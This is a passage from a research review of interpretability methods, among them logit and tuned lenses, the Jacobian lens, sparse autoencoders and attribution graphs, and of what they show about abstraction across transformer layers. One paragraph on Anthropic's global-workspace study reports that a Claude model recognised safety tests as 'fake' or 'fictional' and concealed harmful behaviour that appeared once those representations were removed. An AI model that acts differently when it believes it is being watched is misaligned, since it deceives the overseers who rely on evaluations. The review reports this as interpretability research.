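Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model can do without the layers that hardly change the geometry. In five models and on three tasks, they skipped up to 20 percent of the eligible layers, which excluded the first and last three. Skipping the layers that best preserved neighbours reduced scores by 15.5 percent on average, compared with 12.1 percent for layers chosen at random. Skipping layers whose groups of neighbours already resembled those of the last layer reduced scores by 6.1 percent. A layer can therefore preserve nearly all the neighbours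 and still make a small change to the hidden states that the model's performance depends on.

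## Decoding intermediate layers into words

A language model's output step turns the last layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply the same step to the hidden state after any earlier layer to see which next token it would predict from that state.

### The logit lens and its failures

This technique is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues credit it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. If h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W_U the output matrix and Norm the model's final normalization, then

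LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

This amounts to setting the updates from all later layers to zero. In the "river bank" example, it gives "eroded" a probability of 12 percent at the embedding, 60 percent after the first layer and 73 percent after the second. The readings in GPT-2 also approach the final prediction fairly steadily.

The method works badly in other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the highest-scoring token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word. One likely reason is that many models use the embedding table as their output matrix, so a hidden state that still resembles a token's embedding gives that token a high score. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 on a sample text, even in a version that kept the model's last layer.

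The readings are also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger.

### A learned map for each layer

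The tuned lens adds a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The vector b_ℓ can make up for the average of the missing updates, which needn't be zero, and the matrix can change the directions. The documentation for the researchers' software, *Tuned Lens*, explains that the matrix is necessary because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

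Suppose the first layer of the "river bank" model stored its results for water and riverbank in two spare numbers that the output matrix ignores, and the second layer moved them to their usual places. The logit lens would still give "eroded" only 12 percent after the first layer. A learned matrix that moved the two results to their usual places would raise this to 60 percent.

Besides correcting the directions, the same matrix could add three quarters of the riverbank number to the landform number. The reading would then be 73 percent, the model's final answer, one layer before the model computes it. A tuned lens can therefore reproduce later computation as well as translate what is already there, so its lower error alone doesn't prove that directions shift with depth. The gradual change in covariance and the increase in loss when Belrose and colleagues applied one layer's map to more distant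 layers are better evidence.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, it identifies the directions whose removal most changes the lens's output, then removes the same directions from the hidden states while the model runs. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

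*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) includes the readings for a prompt that asks Llama 3 8B whether a film review is positive or negative, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Top reading at the answer position |
|---|---|
| 0 | an opening bracket |
| 6 | "neighborhood" |
| 7 to 14 | a line break |
| 15 | "289" |
| 19 to 29 | "positive" |

"Neutral" appeared near the top at layer 18, although it is not one of the two permitted answers. The sequence doesn't resemble a progression from simple concepts to abstract ones, since "289" is not a more basic version of "positive". For much of the stack, the words show only that the hidden state doesn't yet favour a sensible answer.

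### Frequent words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, make up about a quarter of the text.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top readings were among those ten tokens, compared with about 33 percent of the model's final predictions. When the first layer's top reading was one of the ten, the final prediction differed about 80 percent of the time. Early readings outside the thousand most common tokens were much rarer, and nearly all of them differed from the final prediction. The other three models showed similar patterns.

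Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that in the early layers the model has gathered little context and retrieved few stored facts, so predicting common words works best. Later layers then replace these with words that fit the context.

But a tuned lens would produce common words even if the model had made no guess. Suppose the hidden states at some layer contained no information about the next token. The lens would then have to give the same distribution q for every text. If p̄ is the average of the model's final distributions, the average divergence is

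average KL = constant − Σ p̄(v) ln q(v)

which is smallest when q = p̄. The best uninformed lens therefore outputs the average prediction. Suppose there are three texts, and the model's final distribution gives "the" 40 percent each time and gives the other 60 percent to "eroded", "lent" and "flooded" respectively. On average, "the" has 40 percent and each of the others has 20. The lens would have "the" as its top reading for all three texts, although it is never the model's own first choice.

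Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias in several ways. They found that its average probability for each token matched the model's final average, but the uninformed lens in the example would match it perfectly. They also point out that the same training produces frequent words only in early layers. One would expect this if later hidden states contained more information about the next token.

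The strongest check was to retrain the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top reading in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, so it is unlikely to appear there just because it is so common in the lens's training data. However, the test changed the weight of only one token.

The untrained logit lens doesn't support the claim that early layers guess common words. In those layers, most of its top predictions fall outside the thousand most common tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lens being unreliable at those depths. Their results are good evidence that a linear map can extract little about the next token from early hidden states. They are much weaker evidence that early layers actively promote frequent words, and they don't show whether those layers build more abstract representations of the words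 already in the text.

The objection also affects their results for parts of speech, because a lens that outputs "the" by default will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the". When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top reading at about layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top reading was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

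### Facts that take several tokens

Names and places are less likely to be default readings. For each model, Gupta and colleagues selected questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts, that the model answered correctly. They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked each token of the answer highest.

Single-token answers appeared on average at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12. If the answer is "New York City", the model predicts "New" before any of the name is in the text, but "New York" is already there when it predicts "City".

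Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. The layer counts don't establish this, because "New" can begin many names and so may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to planning. When the models gave wrong answers, the third token still appeared at an earlier layer than the first, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers on average than single-token ones. The depth at which a word becomes readable thus depends on how the preceding text constrains it, and becoming readable later doesn't make "New" more abstract than "City".

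### Collecting the options and choosing one

Multiple-choice questions allow a closer look because the possible answers are known in advance. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question from one of four tasks, which included judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering MMLU exam questions with options A to D. They used the tuned lens to track each option's average rank.

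The valid options usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the remaining layers. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's top option kept switching, with a bias toward A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" remained ahead on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe the first phase as collecting the options and the second as reasoning between them.

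They tested the division without a lens, using activation patching. They ran the model on a sentiment prompt, saved the hidden state at the answer position after a given layer, and substituted it for the state at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, because its later attention steps could draw on the MMLU question at the preceding positions and rebuild the state. When they patched layers after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

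In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens put the transition too late because lowercase letters or words such as "neutral" took some of the top places.

The patching test shows that by the middle of the stack, the hidden state at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model will give. It is weaker evidence for the second phase because the researchers counted "positive" and "negative" together. The later layers might choose between the two, or earlier layers might have already encoded the choice, with the later layers mainly putting it in a form that the output step can use more easily.

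### When a model commits to an answer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the point at which that choice becomes stable. They used the plain logit lens on four instruction-tuned models and four multiple-choice datasets, with 100 questions for each combination. At every layer they ranked the answer letters by their scores. They defined the hard decision layer as the one with the largest fall in the average rank of the option that the model finally chose:

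hard decision layer = the ℓ that maximizes r_ℓ₋₁ − r_ℓ

where r_ℓ is that average rank after layer ℓ, and rank 1 is the top.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

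The accuracies are for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions on which guessing would score 0.25. The word "hard" fits only Qwen well, because the other three models still gained 8 to 17 percentage points between the layers after the decision and the final output. The decision came at the same layer across all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, but on the hardest dataset, SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite.

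Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the layer is a property of the architecture, since it stayed in place when they changed the number of options and, except for Llama on SuperGPQA, when they fine-tuned Qwen and Llama for one pass through extra questions. But this short fine-tuning started from models that had already learned to answer such questions, so the layer's position could equally result from the original training. The definition would also pick out a layer if the rank improved gradually, since some step is always the largest. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy rose more slowly, from 0.27 to 0.57 and then to 0.77.

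The use of the logit lens matters even more, because accuracy near chance before layer 25 means only that the output matrix can't yet extract the answer from Qwen's hidden states. The model may have selected the answer earlier and stored it in a different direction, so the measured layer is best treated as the latest point at which selection usually occurs. A tuned lens or a causal test on the same questions could locate that point more precisely.

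Commitment in multiple-choice tasks only partly carries over to ordinary text. When Qwen wrote solutions to mathematical word problems, its top token tended to stabilize around layer 25, but the other candidates followed no clear pattern. Later layers don't always improve an answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples contained wrong answers. The accuracy of tuned-lens readings peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one.

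### English words in the middle of multilingual models

Translation separates a word's meaning from its surface form, so it tests abstraction more directly than a multiple-choice letter does. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English text, using prompts in other languages. In their account, the early layers process the input language, the middle layers lean towards English, and the last layers move to the output language. When the model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers might thus decode to "flower" and its last layers to the Chinese word.

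Later researchers call English the "latent language" of Llama 2 and sometimes describe the model as thinking in it. The readings don't show whether the middle layers represent the English word or a concept that belongs to no language. Suppose the hidden state contains only a concept direction c, of length 1. Let the output vector for "flower" be c + e and the one for the Chinese word be c + z, where e and z encode the languages. If e overlaps slightly with c (c · e = 0.2) and z doesn't (c · z = 0), "flower" scores 1.2 and the Chinese word scores 1.0. The lens then ranks "flower" higher, although nothing in the hidden state represents English as such. The overlap could arise because the model learned the concept mainly from English text.

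*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites work by Zhong and colleagues on LLM-jp, a family of models trained on Japanese and English. The models' intermediate layers tend to decode into Japanese, which suggests that the bias towards English in other models comes from their training data. The result is also compatible with a language-neutral representation that lies close to the words of whichever language the model handles best. Features that respond to the same concept in many languages would be better evidence for such a representation.

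The same 2025 study tested whether models answer better when their latent language is stable. It applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3, and labeled the decoded tokens as English, Japanese or Chinese with a language-identification program. To disrupt the middle layers, the study added long passages about a country's culture and history, followed by an instruction to act accordingly. The passages filled 20 to 100 percent of the maximum input length. A consistency score measured how much the readings changed when the dominant language switched between layers, so lower scores meant more consistency.

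When both the questions and the passages were in English, Gemma 3's latent language stayed English and its score stayed at 0.02, but its accuracy on questions about places and cultures fell from 0.29 to 0.12 as the passages grew longer. When LLM-jp-3 was given English questions with Japanese passages, its latent language changed from Japanese to English once the passages filled 60 percent of the input, but its accuracy had no clear trend (0.15, 0.11, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13). The paper concludes that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary, because models adapt to the target language near the last layers.

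Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. Each correlation is calculated from five passage lengths, and longer passages can reduce accuracy without affecting the latent language. Qwen2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese or Chinese questions correctly under any condition, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Japanese and Chinese also share many characters, which makes the language of a single token hard to identify.

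### Words a model could say later

The logit lens and tuned lens are both used to predict the next token, but a model may represent a concept that it mentions only much later or never. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for finding such concepts. The paper comes from Anthropic and studies its Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5.

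Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model is likely to write, both immediately and later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For each layer, the researchers computed the derivative of the final hidden state at position t′ with respect to the hidden state at position t, then averaged over positions, with t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts:

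J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average matters because a concept can affect the next word in a single text for reasons specific to that text. A direction that makes the model more likely to write "bridge" in many contexts is a better candidate for a general representation of the word.

In the "river bank" model, the second layer adds ReLU(2x₃ − 1) to the landform number, where x₃ is the riverbank number. The derivative with respect to x₃ is 2 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't, so if the neuron is active in a quarter of the texts, the average derivative is 0.5. Here x₃ is 0.8, so the Jacobian lens, considering only effects at the same position, adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the landform number after the first layer. This gives "eroded" a probability of 69 percent, between the logit lens's 60 percent, which ignores the second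 layer, and the model's final 73 percent. The Jacobian lens gets its correction from the model's later layers, while the tuned lens learns whatever map best predicts the final output.

Gurnee and colleagues found the readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The readings then showed coherent concepts across a band of layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the word the model was about to produce. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the readings from intermediate layers included "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

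These concepts are more abstract than the input tokens in the ordinary sense, and the model had to compute them. But at the end of the network, more specific output words replace them, as in the models that Voita and colleagues trained to fill in masked tokens. Abstraction therefore doesn't keep increasing up to the last layer.

The researchers also intervened on the hidden states. In some tests, they swapped a state's components along the vectors for two words and left the rest of the state unchanged. In others, they suppressed the combinations of word vectors that the lens identifies. With these suppressed, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In safety evaluations, removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognized a test, could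 bring out harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

In a final test, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without an interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the intermediate readings. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared. Together, the interventions are stronger evidence than decoded words alone, because they connect the representations to behaviour.

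Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe this information, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning. The comparison concerns these functions, and the researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They also note that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops and separate input processors that the theory ascribes to the brain.

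Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) discusses the result from the perspective of their own neuroscientific work and locates the reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. They wrote the commentary after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose team was still revising the original paper, partly in response to their questions, so it isn't an independent replication.

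The boundary of the proposed workspace also depends on how many word vectors can be combined. There are more word vectors than dimensions, so combinations of unlimited size might describe every possible hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few vectors with positive weights, and acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

### What the words leave out

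Most of the information loss from using a lens comes from looking at only the few words with the highest scores. The output matrix has far more rows than the hidden state has numbers, so the full list of scores determines the normalized hidden state exactly unless some of the matrix's columns are redundant.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this loss in three models that process both images and text. They showed the models a picture and asked whether it contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to recover other details from either a hidden state, the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, or only the final scores for those two words. These were the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

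| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Presence of a person in a photograph | Error in the number of background objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" scores, all layers | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| "Yes" and "no" scores, final layer | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The first two columns are accuracies. The question about the photograph never mentioned people, yet a probe could detect them with an accuracy of 0.75 from changes in just two scores across the layers, and a more flexible probe reached 0.90. Someone reading only the words "yes" and "no" would have no reason to suspect this. A linear probe given a larger set of final scores, two for each layer of the model, recovered the object's colour as accurately as one given the hidden state.

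Abstract content may have no word of its own. The mark "preceded by Ada" in an induction head's input has no matching token, and neither does the ABBA pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in middle layers. The hidden rule in Zeng and Wang's experiment is another example, because the models needed it to choose between "left" and "right" but never had to name it. A lens can only express such a representation as a mixture of tokens, which may look like noise. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their basic method, which finds only single-token concepts, though they describe extensions for longer words and phrases.

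Uninterpretable readings in early layers are weak evidence that those layers lack abstract representations, because the layers may contain features that later layers use but that the output matrix can't turn into a familiar word. Readings that do produce a familiar word can still be ambiguous. If "bank" is among the top tokens, it could stand for the riverbank, the lender or the word itself, and the researcher needs the surrounding readings or an intervention to tell which.

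## Features and circuits: whether later features are computed from earlier ones

A word decoded from a hidden state doesn't show how the model computed it. The two versions of the landform neuron in the "river bank" example produce the same hidden states, yet only one computes landform from riverbank. To tell such cases apart in a trained model, researchers identify the features its layers represent and trace which earlier features each one depends on. They call a set of features connected in this way a circuit. An induction head is part of a small circuit, but that circuit's intermediate result is only the identity of the previous token. More recently, researchers have looked for circuits that build concepts out of simpler ones.

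### Joining word pieces into words

The best-documented early step is detokenization, where the first layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation. GPT-2, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece means much alone. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Their model split the word into "Libert" and "arian", and they found neurons that responded to the whole word.

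Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes on MLP neurons to recognize particular word sequences and found neurons that respond to compound words. Geva and colleagues (2023) reported that early layers build a single representation for names such as "Beats Music". Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could recover all the tokens of a multi-token word from one hidden state in an intermediate layer. They describe the assembled words as the model's "inner vocabulary".

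These experiments depend on which words the researcher chooses. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by examining only the weights of GPT-2's first attention step, without running the model on any text. The vector that enters this step at position i is the sum of a token embedding eᵢ and a position vector pᵢ. If W combines a head's query and key matrices, and b is a constant vector, multiplying out the attention score gives (leaving out the scaling factors)

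score(i, j) = eᵢWeⱼ + (pᵢWpⱼ + b · pⱼ) + three other terms

The first term measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of position, and the bracketed terms depend only on position. When the current token is "tarian", the token with the highest affinity in one head is "Liber". For "iens", two heads rank "sap" first, as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the top three in one head are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues scored each of the 12 heads on how well its affinities identify tokens that form a real pair with the current one, where 0.5 is chance. Only some heads are suited to this task. The best scored 0.88, and four scored below 0.5.

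The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. A model needs both kinds of term to read "Michael Phelps met Peter Jackson" correctly, because "Jackson" has a high affinity with both first names. Suppose the affinity is 3 for both, and the position terms add 2 for the previous token and nothing for a token four places back. The scores are then 5 for "Peter" and 3 for "Michael", so softmax gives "Peter" 88 percent of the attention the two names share.

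The weights show where the first layer's attention goes but not how the model uses the result. Bringing "Liber" to the position of "tarian" resembles bringing "river" to "bank". A feature for the whole word still requires a neuron that responds to the combination, so the neurons that Elhage's group found matter too. Together, the attention weights and these neurons support a modest form of layered abstraction, because the model computes a meaningful unit from pieces that mean little on their own.

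The number of layers this takes depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models on five languages. Their tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the models were still reassembling up to layer 3.

### How researchers find features

Beyond single neurons, features are harder to identify. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more features than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which Du and colleagues used on their Othello model, look instead for directions in the hidden state. For a hidden state h, the autoencoder computes

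f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f may have tens of thousands or even millions of entries. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The second part is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without this penalty, the network could simply pass its input through. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can recognize.

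A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP and reproduces the vector that the MLP outputs. An autoencoder describes everything in the hidden state, whereas a transcoder mainly describes what that MLP uses. Grindrod points out that the two kinds of features overlap considerably, since both methods begin by encoding a similar vector.

### Which features survive from one layer to the next

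If every layer re-expressed the text in new terms, few features in one layer should have counterparts in the next. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts using existing autoencoders for models including GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with a separate autoencoder for each layer. They counted a feature as lost if no feature in the next layer had a similar enough direction, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3.

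| Step | Features lost, GPT-2 Small | Features lost, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later steps | 30 to 40% | under 5% |

The threshold, a cosine of 0.3, is about three times the average similarity of random pairs in the paper's data. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, and each of its autoencoders has 24,576 features. Among 24,576 random directions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, so few matches should arise by chance. But two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart. Because the threshold is so lenient, the loss of features at the first step is more striking, and the persistence of features afterwards is less so.

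The pattern suggests that features change greatly in one step near the start, and that many persist after that. Cho and colleagues interpret layer 0 as encoding each token's identity before attention brings in information from other positions. In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 features that responded to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles", were in layer 0. In Gemma-2-2B, such features are not concentrated in layer 0, although the first step is just as abrupt.

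A second measure compares the 50 main directions of the feature dictionaries at neighbouring layers, with 1 for identical sets and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 Small, the value rose from 0.26 at the first step to above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.23 at the first step, between 0.34 and 0.42 over the next four, and 0.51 on average after that. So although most of Gemma's individual features have a counterpart in the next layer, the dictionary's main directions keep changing.

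Some of this persistence is unrelated to abstraction. Features for single tokens survived the first step better than others, and the most closely matched pairs in later layers were mostly for names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". The residual stream can preserve a name without any layer acting on it. Losses at each step can also add up. If each step removed a random 35 percent of features, only 2 percent would remain after nine steps.

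The counts also omit new features, so a layer that kept every existing feature and added a hundred others would have a loss of zero. The study is therefore evidence against the view that each layer replaces the previous layer's features, but it doesn't show whether later layers build new features from the old ones.

### How an attribution graph works

To trace how one feature depends on another, Anthropic's researchers developed a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests on an 18-layer model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

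MLP output at layer m ≈ Σ W_dec(ℓ→m) f_ℓ + b_m

where the sum runs over all layers ℓ up to and including m. A feature that the model maintains through ten layers can then appear once instead of ten times, which makes the connections easier to follow.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder and added "error nodes" to make up for whatever it failed to reproduce. They also kept the original attention weights and normalization fixed, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error nodes. An attribution graph has an arrow for each contribution.

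In the original "river bank" model, the landform feature receives 1.6 from the riverbank feature and −1 from a constant. In the altered model, it receives 2 from the feature for the word "bank", 1.6 from the water feature and −3 from a constant. Both inputs add up to 0.6, but the arrows in the graph come from different features. A graph can therefore distinguish two models that a probe can't, provided that the transcoder has found the right features.

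The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. They inspect the texts that activate each remaining feature and group related features by hand. Then they test the resulting diagram by suppressing or replacing groups of features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that the state is Texas, or by using a memorized association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in the attribution graph.

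On the longer route, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then together promote "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin".

The researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

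In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the intermediate result. They ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer, so the later computation must use the representation of the state. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't U.S. states, but sometimes required stronger activation.

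Two aspects of the method weaken this evidence. To suppress a group of features, Lindsey and colleagues set them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which takes the model outside its normal range. They also hold features before a chosen layer at fixed values, so some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

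The experiment is good evidence that the model computes one result from another within a single pass through its layers. This is less clearly abstraction in the everyday sense, because Texas is a further fact about Dallas, not a more general version of it. The "say a capital" group is a better example of abstraction because it doesn't depend on a particular state. Measuring how often the model works this way requires tests on large samples of questions, not just one prompt.

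### Opposites in three languages

The same researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts share almost no tokens, so any features they have in common must represent something beyond the wording.

In all three graphs, features for size are active at the word "small" in the early layers. In the middle layers, features for opposites become active at the last token. The two groups activate features for largeness that the languages share. Separately, features in the first few layers detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and later features use this to select "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

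If the model represents the operation, the word and the language separately, an experimenter should be able to change any one of them without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this for all three.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites, in the middle layers | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
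| Size, at the word "small" | Features for heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language, at the last token | Features for another language | An opposite of "small" in that language |

Features from an English prompt had the right effect in French and Chinese, so they represent the relation or the word's meaning in a form that doesn't depend on English. This fits Bengio and colleagues' description of a representation that lets separate factors vary independently. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, so the experiment is better evidence of what these features can do than of what they do at normal strength.

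The three circuits are similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs. Shared features tended to have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. This may explain why a logit lens decodes the middle layers of some multilingual models into English.

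To check how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features activated by paragraphs on many topics with those activated by their translations. They divided the number of shared features by the number active in either version, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model, so independence from language rises and then falls with depth. The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese.

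A model can reuse features well beyond translation. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time at minute 6. It was also active in citations of a journal called *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence for a single abstract feature with a consistent effect, since neither the table nor the citations resemble a sum in topic or format.

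### Multilingual models with different training data

Claude's training data contain far more English than Chinese, which could affect where shared features appear. Harrasse and colleagues varied this directly. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text, and trained a cross-layer transcoder on each. They measured how many languages a feature serves by its normalized entropy:

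H = −Σ p_l ln p_l / ln 5

where p_l is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

Average scores, weighted by how often each feature was active, were low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again near the end. This pattern changed little with the proportion of English in the training data, and even a model trained without any English had it, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. An existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, had a similar rise and fall, but a four-layer model trained on children's stories did not.

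Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle region is a property of the architecture. The experiment without English shows that the region can form without it, but the flat scores of the four-layer model suggest that the architecture alone isn't enough to produce it. The training mixture also had some effect, since the overlap between the features of English and those of other languages rose from 77 to 84 percent as the share of English increased.

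A feature can have high entropy without being abstract, since a feature for commas could be equally active in all five languages and score 1. The attribution graphs provide better evidence because they connect middle-layer features for related words to the model's answer. Interventions on the late layers also separated language from content. When the researchers switched off the frequently active features for one language and added those for another, words in the new language rose in the ranking, though getting exactly the right word usually required further changes.

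### Steps that a graph can miss or invent

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the right answer through different steps from the original model. This is a particular risk when studying depth, because the cross-layer design lets a feature write directly to later layers. In the "river bank" example, a single layer-1 feature could add 0.8 to the riverbank number in layer 1 and 0.6 to the landform number in layer 2. This would reproduce both MLP outputs for that text, and the sparsity penalty favours it because it uses one active feature instead of two. The graph would then show one step where the original model takes two.

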